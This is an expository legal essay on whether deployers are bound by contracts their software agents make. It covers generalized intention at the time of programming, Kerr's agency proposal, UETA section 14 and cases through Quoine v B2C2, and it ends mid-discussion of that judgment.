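# Generalized Intention at the Time of Programming in Electronic Agent Contract Law

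## Why a contract made by a machine raises a question about intention

Electronic agent contract law deals with agreements that software makes without a person reviewing each one. For example, an online shop may confirm orders overnight, or a warehouse system may reorder stock from a supplier's system. Lawyers call such software an electronic agent, though the name does not make it an agent in law. The person or firm that puts the software to use is the deployer, and the other party to the agreement is the counterparty.

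Contract law rests on intention. People take on contractual duties because they mean to, or at least because they behave as if they did. When an electronic agent makes a sale, there may be nobody who had that sale in mind. One response is that the deployer formed a generalized intention earlier, when programming the software or setting it to work, to be bound by whatever agreements it went on to make. A specific intention, by contrast, concerns a particular offer, acceptance or set of terms. The idea of generalized intention goes back to *Can Computers Make Contracts?* (1996), by Tom Allen and Robin Widdison, two legal scholars at the University of Durham.

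Thirty years on, English law has no official answer. In November 2021 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded in *Smart contracts* that existing law can support contracts that run automatically as computer programs. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on liability for AI harms. But according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the statement expressly left out the formation of contracts by AI.

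### What makes a contract

Allen and Widdison start from the standard requirements for a contract. It needs at least two definite parties, who must reach an agreement and intend it to have legal force (the "intention to create legal relations"). Each party must also give or promise something in return for what it gets ("consideration").

To decide whether people have agreed, a court normally looks for an offer and an acceptance. An offer is a communication definite enough that a "yes" would complete the deal, made by someone who appears willing to be bound by that answer. An acceptance is a reply that matches the offer and shows assent to it. Advertisements, catalogs and shop displays usually only invite the customer to make an offer.

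Judges do not examine the parties' private thoughts to decide whether they agreed, although agreement is traditionally called a "meeting of minds." The standard illustration is *Smith v. Hughes*, decided by the Queen's Bench in 1871. Hughes, who trained racehorses, looked at a sample of oats from a farmer named Smith and ordered forty to fifty quarters at a fixed price. When the first sixteen quarters came, he refused to pay because the oats were new and he had wanted old ones, the only kind racehorses can eat. A jury sided with Hughes, but the judges found fault with the directions it had received and ordered a new trial. If nobody had mentioned age when the two men made the bargain, Hughes's private belief that the oats were old did not release him from it.

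One of the judges, Blackburn, stated the rule that lawyers still cite, known as the objective test. If a man behaves so that a reasonable person would think he was agreeing to the other side's terms, and the other side contracts with him on that belief, he is bound as if he had meant to agree. This remains the law. The UKSC Blog's *Case Comment RTS Flexible Systems Limited v Molkerei Alois Muller GmbH* quotes a 2010 UK Supreme Court judgment in which Lord Clarke said that a binding contract depends on what the parties communicated by words or conduct, not on their subjective state of mind.

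Courts also judge the intention to create legal relations objectively. They presume it in ordinary commercial deals, and anyone who denies it bears a heavy burden of proof.

### A sale the seller never hears of

Allen and Widdison test these rules on an invented sale of widgets. A buyer who has never dealt with the seller before connects to the seller's computer and asks the price. The computer checks the stock, then calculates and quotes a price using knowledge it has acquired and a complex formula it has evolved, both on its own. The buyer orders a quantity at that price. The computer replies that it accepts, has the widgets sent out and debits the buyer's bank account, and the seller never learns of any of this.

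Ordinary contract rules cover most of this example. Putting the computer online is probably no more an offer than a shop window display is, and a court would likely treat the quoted price as mere information. The buyer's order is definite and looks seriously meant, so it is the offer. The computer's reply matches the order and reads like an acceptance. But an acceptance has to show somebody's intention to assent. Allen and Widdison ask whose intention the reply shows, and they consider three candidates.

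A computer is not a legal person and so cannot be a party to a contract. If the only intention on the selling side is the computer's, the two parties have not agreed on anything. The Canadian legal scholar Ian Kerr went further in *Spirits in a Material World* (1999) and argued that the software of the time could not form the necessary intention at all.

The intention might be the seller's, since the seller is at least a person. But this seller did not specifically intend this sale, because they knew nothing of the buyer, the quantity or the price.

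The relevant intention might instead be the seller's, as embodied in the stored program. This is the most promising candidate, because people do leave standing instructions and these are legally effective. It works as long as the program records what the seller decided, but here the computer arrived at the formula by itself, and the seller might have been appalled to see the price it produced.

The same problem arises with the intention to create legal relations, unless a court simply applies the usual commercial presumption. It also affects consideration until the widgets are delivered and paid for, when each side has actually given something. Before then, the seller has given only a promise issued by a computer, and a promise counts only if someone meant to be bound by it. The problem is therefore most serious between confirmation and delivery. For example, the market price might double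 that afternoon, and the seller, seeing the order for the first time, might refuse to ship.

The buyer has a strong argument under the objective test, because the buyer saw an acceptance, any reasonable buyer would have believed it, and the seller's ignorance is as irrelevant as Hughes's private thoughts about oats. Kerr, however, doubted that this solves the problem. The weakness is that the test is a way of interpreting a party's words or conduct, so there has to be some conduct to interpret. Hughes knew he was placing an order with Smith, and the test overrode only his unspoken belief about what he was ordering. The widget seller said nothing to this buyer and did nothing about this sale. The seller did make a computer available, perhaps months earlier, but whether that counts as agreeing to this sale is in dispute.

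### Conduits, fixed instructions and autonomous systems

The question about intention does not arise for every use of a computer. When two traders negotiate by email, their computers only carry messages that a person wrote and meant, so the analysis is the same as for a letter or a telephone call.

A machine that carries out fixed instructions acts with less direct involvement from its owner. Allen and Widdison give the example of a computer set to accept any offer for widgets at or above a certain price, with no power to change that price. The human trader chose the rule and is the only one who can alter it, so the program can fairly be said to embody the trader's intention. The trader may have made that choice long before the customer's offer, but the law has never required the intention and the agreement to exist at the same moment.

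Trade of this kind was already common in the 1990s. By the end of 1993, some 10,000 companies in the United States and Canada were using electronic data interchange, in which one company's computer exchanges standardized messages with another's. In *Computers as Agents* (1997), John Fischer describes how the buyer's computer monitors inventory and sends the supplier a purchase order when stock falls below a set level. The supplier's computer may process the order, send an acknowledgment and issue the bill. No one on either side need be aware of any particular order.

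The seller's ignorance cannot be the whole difficulty in the widget sale, because a firm that reorders stock automatically is just as ignorant of each order. The older systems avoided the difficulty for two reasons. First, the firms generally signed an "interchange agreement" before they began trading, which supplied the legal framework for every later order. Allen and Widdison made their widget sale a one-off between strangers to remove this support. Second, a person had fixed the rule that the computer applied.

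Allen and Widdison define autonomous machines as ones that can learn from experience, modify the instructions in their own programs, devise new ones, and make decisions based on the instructions they have modified or created. An automatic machine only follows instructions someone has given it. If a seller writes a rule to charge cost plus ten percent, the seller has in a sense decided every price in advance, including prices never worked out. But if the system develops its own pricing rule from its trading experience, the price doesn't follow from any earlier human decision. Allen and Widdison concluded that a court applying traditional doctrine strictly could uphold contracts made through computers that act as conduits or follow fixed instructions, but would have to treat agreements generated by an autonomous computer as invalid.

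They thought, with good reason, that this was an odd place for the law to draw a line. The buyer in the widget sale cannot tell whether the price came from a fixed table or a formula the computer evolved, and he consents in the same way in either case. The seller may be happy with the price too. Yet the existence of the contract would depend on a fact about the software that neither of them cared about.

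### Vending machines and a car park

Computers cause more trouble for contract law than the vending machines people have used for generations. This is because the owner of an ordinary vending machine decides everything that matters before the customer arrives: what is for sale, how much of it, and at what price.

The best-known English judgment on contracting with a machine is the Court of Appeal's *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970). In 1964, Francis Thornton drove to an automatic car park in the City of London that had no attendant. A notice outside gave the charges and stated that cars were parked at the owner's risk. As he drove in, a light turned from red to green and a machine pushed out a ticket. Small print on the ticket referred to conditions displayed on a pillar inside, which purported to free the company from liability for injury to customers. Thornton was badly hurt in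 an accident when he came back for his car, and the trial judge found the company half to blame. The company relied on the ticket to deny liability.

The company lost. Lord Denning analysed the contract in terms of offer and acceptance. The owner makes the offer by holding the machine out as ready to take the customer's money, on the terms of the notice placed on or near it. The customer accepts by putting the money in or, in Thornton's case, by driving up to the entrance and so turning the light green. The contract exists before the ticket appears, so the ticket cannot change it. A customer could argue with a booking clerk, but it would be no use to "protest to the machine, even swear at it." The other two judges agreed that the company should lose but would not commit themselves on exactly when the contract was formed, so this analysis is Lord Denning's alone.

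On that analysis, the owner's intention is easy to find in the notice, where the owner set out the terms for the customer to accept. In the widget sale, by contrast, the customer makes the offer and the computer accepts it, at a price that appeared on no notice because no person had set it.

### The insurer that blamed its computer

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit dealt more directly with a business that disowned what its computer had done. The case concerned a Kansas motorist whose car insurance had lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on October 4, he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he mailed a check for six months' premium to State Farm's local agent, then went to see the agent and told him about the accident. The agent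 forwarded the check to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment.

By October 6 a claims adjuster and the claims superintendent at the regional office knew what had happened and doubted that Bockhorst had cover. Meanwhile another division fed the check into the computer in the usual way. The computer, which had no data about the accident, automatically produced a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. on October 4, forty-four minutes before the collision. The company mailed the notice on October 10 and only told Bockhorst on November 18 that it was refusing cover.

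The dispute was about waiver, the giving up of a legal right, rather than offer and acceptance. The outcome still depended on intention because, under Kansas law, a party waives a known right only if it gives it up intentionally and with full knowledge of the facts. State Farm argued that it had intended nothing and that the notice was the unavoidable product of a computer's processes.

The court disagreed on every point. The company's staff knew about the accident before the notice went out, and a company cannot treat one department's knowledge as separate from another department's actions. The agent could also have prevented the notice by passing on what he knew. The court reasoned that a computer works only on the information and directions that people give it: "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." State Farm's employees had made the mistakes, so State Farm had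 to provide the cover.

The result seems right, and Allen and Widdison approved of it, remarking that treating the computer as a passive device was the simplest course on those facts. But the reasoning depends on the facts. State Farm's computer was automatic, so the court could trace the error to a person who had left something out. Some employees also knew about the accident and could have stopped the notice. The court's premise about how computers work fairly described an insurer's system in 1969, but it is not true of a machine that writes some of its own instructions.

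In the widget sale, the human decision closest to the acceptance is the seller's choice to let the computer trade at all. The seller made that choice before this buyer appeared and without any particular sale in mind. No clerk left out a fact, and no manager knew about the order and let it through, so whether there is a contract depends on whether the seller's early, indefinite intention can substitute for a specific one.

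## How a general intention formed in advance is said to bind the user

Allen and Widdison thought that courts could treat the seller's "generalized and indirect intention to be bound by computer-generated agreements", formed in advance, as enough to make each agreement binding. Nobody would have to find a human decision behind the particular acceptance. The widget seller would be bound because the seller wanted the computer to make sales and presumably meant to honor them.

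They asked how the law should change, since the doctrine of 1996 would not uphold every agreement a computer made. They thought relaxing the intention requirement was the "most likely route" for the courts, because it would give traders the result they wanted with the least damage to existing doctrine. The theory is therefore partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. Most people who put a selling machine online probably do mean to honor its sales, and the dispute is over whether that general intention is legally sufficient.

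Allen and Widdison's wording supports two readings of whether a contract still requires human intention. They write that human intention "need not underlie the making of an offer or an acceptance," and then, as if it were the same thing, that a generalized intention is sufficient. But dropping a requirement is different from letting something weaker satisfy it. Suppose an engineer accidentally connects a test version of a sales system to the live network, and it starts taking orders. The firm could argue that it had no generalized intention, but this would help only if the law still required one.

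### Four ways to tie the user to the deal

Generalized intention is easy to confuse with three other ways of holding a deployer to agreements its machine makes. The four differ in when the intention arises, what it is about, and what happens when a program rewrites itself.

| Basis for binding the deployer | When the intention arises | What it is about | If the program rewrites itself |
|---|---|---|---|
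| Specific intention stored in a fixed program | When a person sets the rule | The terms that the rule produces | Fails, because no person chose the new rule |
| Generalized intention | When the deployer makes the computer available | Being bound by whatever agreements it makes | Survives |
| Fiction that every output is the user's own statement | At each message, by pretense | Whatever the message says | Survives, because the court ignores the change |
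| Standing offer to honor the machine's deals | When the deployer makes the offer known | Keeping a promise to anyone who orders | Should survive, if the offer is wide enough |

The phrase "time of programming" best suits a program with fixed rules. The trader settles the terms while writing the rule, so it makes sense to date the intention to that moment. Once the program starts changing its own rules, they no longer match what the trader decided.

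Generalized intention depends on deploying the computer rather than programming it, and the deployer may have programmed nothing. A merchant who licenses trading software forms the intention to be bound when putting it to work, while the supplier's programmers, who wrote the software, never planned to sell a widget. Since the merchant's intention was never about the software's internal rules, it survives changes to them. This is the theory's main attraction, but also a reason for unease, because an intention that fits any contract gives a court very little information about the particular contract before it.

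The fiction goes further, in that a court would treat the computer like a telephone or fax machine and regard everything it produced as coming directly from its user. Allen and Widdison saw some merit in this because contract doctrine could stay unchanged, the user chose to bring in the machine, and the people who program and control it would have a strong incentive to watch it carefully.

They still found the fiction too harsh, because a user would have to answer for the vast range of contractual messages a computer can issue, including those that the other side should have known were wrong. They imagine a vending machine that drops two drinks for the price of one. The buyer can hardly argue that the owner has changed her mind about the price, but a court that treats every output as the owner's statement would have to accept that argument. Ooi (2019), in *Contracts Formed by Software*, makes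 the same complaint about what he calls the "mere tools" theory, which binds users to any malfunction. Under a generalized intention, by contrast, courts could still develop rules about what people who trade through computers reasonably expect.

The standing offer is the most traditional of the four. In *Great Northern Railway v. Witham* (1873), Judge Brett gave the example of a man who promises another man £100 for going to York. The second man promises nothing in return, but he earns the money if he goes. Lawyers call this a unilateral contract. Allen and Widdison's version is "If you order goods from my computer, I promise to supply those goods." The human trader makes this promise personally, and may make it to the whole world, provided buyers clearly understand the arrangement before they order.

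Allen and Widdison discuss the standing offer alongside fixed programs, then conclude that traditional doctrine would still not accommodate the autonomous computer, which seems too pessimistic. If a seller publicly promises to honor whatever price the computer quotes, the promise covers that price whether it comes from a fixed table or from a formula the computer evolved. But the widget seller published no such promise. Allen and Widdison suggest that making the computer available could itself be the offer, although they said earlier that mere availability probably is not one. A court that inferred a promise from deployment alone would be doing much the same as one that relied on generalized intention.

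### The argument from unread contracts

Allen and Widdison present their proposal as an extension of a familiar rule that people who sign a contract without reading it must normally keep to its terms. The leading English authority is *L'Estrange v. F. Graucob, Limited* (1934), reported by ICLR. Harriet L'Estrange, who ran a café, signed an order for an automatic cigarette machine. When it did not work properly, she sued for breach of an implied warranty that it would be fit for use. She lost because a clause in small print excluded all implied warranties. In a passage quoted in a later judgment on the legal website Trans-Lex, Lord Justice Scrutton held that a signature binds the signer unless there was fraud or misrepresentation, and that it is "wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not."

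A person who signs a contract can owe duties under terms they never considered, so contract law does not require a specific intention about every term. Allen and Widdison cite other authorities for this rule but take their explanation of it from Patrick Atiyah, an Oxford contract scholar. Atiyah wrote that the signer is "liable because of what he does rather than what he intends," since other people are likely to rely on the signature and it is reasonable for them to do so. Making a computer available for trade is also likely to produce agreements on which others will rely. Allen and Widdison argue that if signing binds the signer, it seems reasonable that deploying the computer should bind its user.

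This argument concerns agreement. For the intention to create legal relations, Allen and Widdison rely on the usual commercial presumption. If a court applies it to computer trading, it need not look closely at the intention behind each offer and acceptance.

The moral case rests mostly on reciprocity. Allen and Widdison accept as a broad principle that people should not owe obligations they did not choose, but they think contract law also protects reliance and the exchange of benefits. When computers make the agreements, consent matters less. Reliance is also often diffuse, because traders depend on the network in general to produce valid agreements and may not suffer a specific loss from one failed sale. The remaining argument is that the deployer hopes to profit from other people's promises and so must accept the burden of the promises its computer generates in return. Otherwise the widget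 seller could keep the sales that turned out well and disown the rest.

There is also a commercial argument for binding the user. If agreements made through electronic agents had no legal force, a significant share of deals that used to be binding would fall outside the law as trade moved onto computer networks, for no good business reason. Traders also could not sell these agreements to one another, as they do with other contracts, for example in futures markets.

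The step that depends on Atiyah is the least secure of these. *Patrick Atiyah* (Goudkamp, 2020), a British Academy memoir, describes Atiyah's wider thesis that contractual liability may be an outgrowth of liabilities based on benefit or reliance. The analysis in his book on promises won few supporters, and the philosopher Joseph Raz said that it depended on "an untenable view of promises." Atiyah himself wrote in 1982 that expectations and reliance cannot make a promise binding on their own, and that socially accepted values must also determine which reliance deserves protection.

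That qualification barely weakens the widget buyer's case, since few people today would say that a customer is wrong to rely on an online shop's confirmation. The bigger problem is that Atiyah's explanation makes the generalized intention unnecessary. If people are liable for what they do rather than what they intend, the deployer is liable for putting the computer to work. Allen and Widdison's best argument for a weaker kind of intention is therefore an argument that intention matters less than lawyers suppose.

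The signature rule can be defended without relying on Atiyah. In the *Canadian Bar Review*, Samek discusses an article by a critic, Spencer, who measured *L'Estrange* against the objective test from *Smith v. Hughes*. In Spencer's version of the test, words carry the meaning that the person addressed reasonably gave them. A signature would then bind because it looks like assent. On the same reasoning, a seller who connects an order-taking computer is telling buyers that its acceptances count. This keeps the analogy with signatures and provides some conduct by the seller to interpret under the objective test, though that conduct is directed at buyers in general.

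### What the signer knows and the deployer does not

Allen and Widdison concede that the analogy is imperfect. Harriet L'Estrange knew that she was buying a cigarette machine, and from whom, and was unaware only of a clause, whereas the widget seller does not know that there is a sale. Their proposal would extend the signature rule from ignorance of the terms to ignorance of the contract itself.

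The exceptions to the signature rule suggest that this difference matters. Allen and Widdison cite *Foster v. MacKinnon* (1869), a classic authority for the narrow defense available to people who sign a fundamentally different kind of document from the one they think they are signing. If a mistake that basic can undo a signature, then knowing nothing of the contract is also significant.

But the deployer knows more than someone who was misled about a document. She set up the machine to make contracts, so she knows that there will be some and roughly what sort, though not which ones or when. A closer comparison might be a shopkeeper who signs a stack of blank order forms and leaves them on the counter. Most people would hold him to the orders placed on those forms, at least if they were the kind his shop could expect. The analogy with unread contracts therefore supports the theory, but most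 strongly for deals of the kind the deployer had in mind.

Allen and Widdison also worried about consumers. They relied on a presumption that parties intend to create legal relations, which belongs to commercial dealings, but they expected an "electronic shopping mall" to open soon. Courts would then have to extend the presumption to household purchases, and if that hurt consumers, judges or legislators could refuse to let it operate against them. The danger is greater when the consumer's own software does the buying than when a person orders from a shop's computer, because the person ordering has a specific intention to buy.

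Courts have already limited the signature rule for some customers. In *Tilden Rent-A-Car Co. v. Clendenning* (1978), the Ontario Court of Appeal refused to enforce an exclusion clause against a man who had signed a car rental form, holding that a signature on a standard form binds only when it is reasonable to believe that the signer consented to the terms. Anyone who uses the signature rule to bind deployers should expect the same limit to apply.

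Allen and Widdison worried most that generalized intention, meant as an exception, might become the rule. If autonomous computers came to handle most trade, most contracts would rest on generalized intention, and the traditional analysis would govern only the remainder. They did not think this was a reason to give up the proposal, but they said lawyers should decide consciously whether to abandon the last trace of a meeting of human minds.

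One reply is that courts abandoned that idea long ago. Hoffman, an American contracts scholar writing in 2026, quotes the blunt statement in *Lucy v. Zehmer* that the parties' mental assent is "not requisite for the formation of a contract." But in that case, a man had written out and signed an agreement to sell his farm, and later said he was joking. The court could ignore what he was thinking because he had plainly made that particular bargain. The widget seller has done nothing comparable to make a particular bargain.

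### Why not make the computer a person?

Another option would be to treat the computer as a legal person, as the law already treats companies and, for some purposes, ships. Allen and Widdison took this option seriously and pointed out that the court in the State Farm case could have found that the computer was an independent agent acting within its authority, and the insurer would still have lost. If both approaches lead to the same result, the choice between them depends largely on cost and convenience.

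They did not think computers had a relevant moral claim to personhood, since the point was to protect the people trading and the computer had no interest of its own in the sale. They were more impressed by a social argument. Drawing on the legal theorist Gunther Teubner, they suggested that pressure for legal personality would build once people saw the computer, rather than its owner, as the source of its messages. To judge whether a computer understands bargaining, they proposed looking for a trading strategy, much as we conclude that a child understands bargaining when she starts to negotiate sensibly.

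The practical objection to giving computers legal personality was that, for the time being, it would cost more than relying on generalized intention. Somebody would have to decide whether the "person" was the hardware or the software, which might be spread over several sites and maintained by different people. A public register could settle this, as it does for companies. But a company gets limited liability and a continuing legal identity from registration, while registering a computer would only make its agreements enforceable. Traders willing to register could achieve that more cheaply by signing an interchange agreement. Allen and Widdison expected the balance to shift over the longer term, perhaps toward treating a human and a computer together as a kind of partnership with its own legal personality.

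### What the American statute does with intention

Three years later, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws reached the same result in its *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model statute for U.S. states to enact. Under section 14, two electronic agents can make a contract with each other even if "no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms that resulted. The section also covers contracts between an electronic agent and a human being, and it leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law.

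According to the official comment, section 14 allows a contract to be formed even if no human intended one at the time, because in an automated deal "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine."

This is close to Allen and Widdison's theory, but it blurs an important distinction between the rules a person wrote ("programing") and their deployment ("use"). Other comments also bring in something like the fiction. Under these comments, an electronic agent is a tool with no will of its own, so whoever employs it is generally responsible for the results, and its actions count as that person's. For a computer that reorders stock when it falls to a fixed level, all these explanations give the same result, so the drafters had no need to choose.

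The Act assumes that an electronic agent can perform only within its preset programming. But a comment adds that software might learn to act autonomously during the Act's useful life, and it quotes Allen and Widdison's description of machines that modify their own instructions. If that happened, courts could interpret "electronic agent" to include learning systems. The comment does not explain how intention could come from programming that no person wrote, so a court would have to rely on the use of the machine instead.

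Neither the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* nor the Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction*, the versions of section 14 in force in those states, mentions intention. The claim that intention flows from programming and use comes from the drafters' commentary, so whether the statute finds an intention or dispenses with one depends partly on whether the commentary counts. In 1996, the drafters of a related proposal for the Uniform Commercial Code explained a very similar rule in nearly the opposite way. In a note quoted by Fischer, they described contracts without human review as an adaptation "away from traditional norms of consent and agreement" and warned that requiring human assent could make trade less efficient and more prone to error.

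The intention probably doesn't produce the result if one group of drafters can defend much the same rule by saying the intention exists and another by saying it is unnecessary. This is consistent with *The Phantom Agent*, in which Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that legal intent has never been a simple report of anyone's state of mind. In their account, courts infer it, impute it and sometimes invent it in order to assign blame and manage risk.

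A legislature can also attribute a computer's output to a person without explaining how it came from that person. Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 does this for works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as the author, without requiring the fiction that this person composed it.

Still, UETA requires some human choice. Under section 5, the Act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court may infer this from the circumstances. Agreeing to deal electronically is less than intending to be bound by whatever a machine agrees to, but it is a person's decision, and the firm whose test system went live by accident could say that it never made it. The fairest reading is that section 14 requires no specific intention but assumes a general willingness to trade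 by machine, which the comment then describes as the intention the law requires. In the same year, Kerr described such statutes as treating electronic devices merely as extensions of their users, and asked what further provisions this rule would need.

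## When the machine makes a contract its user did not foresee

Kerr thought these statutes should limit the user's liability. He accepted that users should be bound by most contracts their machines made, but a rule that attributes every output to the user gives the machine "an unlimited power to bind" that user. Kerr considered this unjust and impractical, since merchants would hesitate to use software that could commit them to anything.

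He accepted the basic case for attribution, including the argument from reliance and the comparison with unread contracts, and he saw merit in placing the risk on the person best able to control it. But he noticed that the reliance argument is weaker when two machines deal with each other, because there may be no human who relied on anything. He also thought that if the software malfunctions, it may be fairer to hold its developer responsible than its user. Reliance also gives no reason to protect a counterparty who knew that the user did not want the deal.

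### Where the objective test gives out

Kerr agreed that the objective test works when software only passes on or carries out what its user decided. He thought it failed once a machine originates an offer that its user neither knew of nor predicted. The user has then done nothing that would lead a reasonable person to think she was agreeing to those terms. Only the machine appears to agree, and a machine cannot take on an obligation. The recipient may rely on the offer, but Kerr did not think this reliance made it the user's promise.

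Kerr's argument goes too far. Suppose a wholesaler connects a purchasing system to its suppliers, and the system places an ordinary order that nobody at the firm predicted. The supplier would reasonably think that the wholesaler stood behind the order, because the order looks normal and the wholesaler connected the system to place orders. The argument is much stronger for an offer so strange that no sensible recipient would think the user meant it.

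### The super-agent

Kerr's main example is of this stranger kind. He imagines a manufacturer that hands its purchasing over to one program, a "super-agent," which monitors stocks, tracks how fast the factory uses them, negotiates with suppliers and places orders. The priorities the manufacturer has given it are to bid more urgently as supplies run down, keep stocks small to save warehouse space, hold the factory's consumption at a certain level, and favor some suppliers over others.

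Each order depends on how the program balances these priorities, and the average user would find the result difficult or impossible to predict. Kerr thought that a complex enough program would eventually make a decision that was perfectly logical and completely unintended. For example, a program working correctly might respond to a shortage of one part and a nearly full warehouse by offering fifty times the usual price for a small delivery the next morning. A supplier then snaps up the offer, knowing that the manufacturer would never have agreed to it.

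If a purchasing manager had typed the wrong price, the manufacturer could plead unilateral mistake, which may release a party from a contract when the other side knew of the error. Kerr argued that full attribution removes this defense, because if the law ignores the machine and treats the offer as the manufacturer's own, the manufacturer offered exactly what it appeared to offer and there was no mistake. He thought the defense could apply only if the law recognized the machine as an intermediary, so that its offer could differ from what the manufacturer wanted.

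The statutes drafted in 1999 did little for someone whose own machine had made a bad offer. Under UETA and its Canadian counterpart, a person who ordered 10,000,000 units instead of 10 from a machine could undo the error if the machine gave her no chance to correct it, but the machine's user had no similar relief. A third proposal, the American Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, denied effect to contracts resulting from "electronic mistake" but never defined the term.

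Kerr probably overstates how far attribution rules out a claim of mistake. The law can treat an offer as a company's own and still recognize that the company was mistaken, as it does when a clerk mistypes a price. UETA also left the ordinary law of mistake in place. But the clerk meant to type a different number, whereas the manufacturer had no belief about this particular offer, so courts may not find the false belief they look for.

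### Borrowing from the law of agency

Kerr rejected the idea that the law must treat a machine either as a person or as a mere tool. Roman slaves were not legal persons, yet they ran much of Rome's commerce and could make contracts that affected their masters' legal position. Kerr didn't admire the details of the early rule, under which, as he describes it, a slave's contract bound the third party but bound the master only if he had authorized it. A master could therefore send slaves out to trade without authority, keep the good bargains and repudiate the rest.

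In modern agency law, an agent is someone who can change the legal position of another person, the principal. The internal side of this law covers the duties that principal and agent owe each other, and the external side determines when an agent's dealings bind the principal to outsiders. Kerr wanted to borrow only the external side, because software has no rights or duties.

The principal's express or implied consent gives the agent actual authority. An agent also has apparent authority when the principal makes it look to outsiders as if the agent acts for her and an outsider relies on that appearance. Kerr would apply both kinds of authority to software. A deployer would escape liability only if the machine had gone beyond what she consented to and she had done nothing to make it look authorized.

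This deals well with the super-agent. The manufacturer consented to the program buying supplies, but presumably not at fifty times the usual price, so the program lacked actual authority. The supplier can't rely on apparent authority either, because he knew the program lacked authority. An honest supplier who accepted a slightly high bid would keep his contract, since he would have had no reason to think the program had exceeded its limits.

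Kerr also borrowed ratification, by which a principal can approve an unauthorized deal afterwards and make it binding from the start. If parts suddenly became scarce, the manufacturer might want the expensive delivery after all. But an "undisclosed principal", one the third party did not know the agent was dealing for, cannot ratify. Kerr liked this restriction because it would encourage deployers to tell customers that they were dealing with a machine, and customers who knew this would be less likely to attempt a counteroffer that the machine could not process.

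Ratification could bring back a little of the Roman master's advantage, because a deployer who can choose whether to adopt an unauthorized deal may wait to see which way the market moves. Kerr did not address this, and a statute based on his proposal would need a time limit on ratification or a right for the counterparty to withdraw.

### Two objections to the agency proposal

The obvious objection is that software cannot be an agent in law. Section 1.04 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, requires a person to have the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. A comment on the section states that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. It is an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways nobody anticipated.

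Kerr had already conceded most of this in 1999. He accepted that agency law applies only to legal persons, and proposed that a statute should extend its external rules to electronic devices. He argued that this would not be a major change, because an agent doesn't need the capacity to make the contract for itself. A child can make a contract as someone's agent even if the same contract would not bind the child personally. Courts have also allowed a company that could not carry on an insurance business to act as agent for one that could. The principal's intention is the one that counts, and according to a leading textbook that Kerr quotes, the agent may not even need to know that it has authority.

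A legislature could rely on this reply, but a judge could not. A child lacks full capacity but is still a person, so the example shows only that an agent doesn't need full capacity. A statute would have to allow an agent that isn't a person. Kerr thought Australia might already have done this in its Electronic Transactions Act 1999, which attributed a message to its purported sender if it was sent with that person's authority. But he found it unclear whether this covered messages sent by software.

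A deeper objection is that the obvious source for the limits of a machine's authority is what the deployer intended when she set it to work. In Kerr's example, a program with authority to buy certain shares would also have implied authority to do whatever is necessary in the usual course of business to complete the purchase. Kerr asks whether that includes opening a line of credit, and what would happen if the program borrowed from an illegitimate lender. If the deployer never considered borrowing, a court must work out how far her general consent extended. The same problem arises if the program passes part of the job to another program she has never heard of.

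Actual authority therefore looks much like generalized intention with a boundary, because Kerr's deployer also consents in advance and in general terms. Agency law keeps the earlier intention but requires a court to decide what that intention covered. Apparent authority, the other half of the proposal, is more independent of that intention because it depends on what the deployer led others to believe. It will often be the half that matters for a stranger who sees only the machine's messages.

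### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Eighteen years after Kerr's article, two trading programs made a contract at least as strange as the super-agent's. The resulting dispute reached the Singapore Court of Appeal in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, continually placing buy and sell orders so that other users had someone to trade with. B2C2 was also a market-maker there, and its software traded with minimal human intervention.

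On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own quoting program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to exchange ether and bitcoin. Over the next six days, the number of existing orders fell. B2C2's software normally calculated its prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, knew the software would stall if there were too few orders, so he had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether. The market rate at the time was about 0.04 bitcoin.

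Two other users had borrowed ether from Quoine. With so few orders left, the exchange's system calculated that these users might be unable to repay, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was soon B2C2's fallback price. In thirteen trades on April 19, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,092 bitcoin.

Quoine canceled the trades the next day, although filled orders were irreversible under its terms. B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the buyers had made a unilateral mistake about the price.

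The court first had to explain how the trades could be contracts when neither side knew of them beforehand. It relied on a 2007 English High Court case about software that issued insurance policies automatically, where the insurers had undertaken to honor the policies even when they were temporarily unaware of them. Similarly, the traders on Quoine's exchange had chosen to deal through algorithms and were content to abide by the results, at least within the "programmed parameters." This reasoning comes close to Allen and Widdison's theory. The court did not need to extend it to a machine that devises its own rules, because B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output.

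The programmer's state of mind became relevant only when the court turned to mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court may also set a contract aside if the other party merely ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. To decide what B2C2 knew about the buyers' error, the court looked to what Boonen knew. It did not treat his intentions as the source of the contract, so the judgment supports the idea of intention at the time of programming only indirectly.

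Quoine wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face on the floor of an exchange, where B2C2 would have realized that nobody wanted to pay such a price. The trial judge and the majority on appeal rejected this as artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade in a different way. The trial judge considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. The majority also considered what he knew after that, up to the moment of contract, because otherwise a person who learned of a mistake after writing the program could leave it running and profit.

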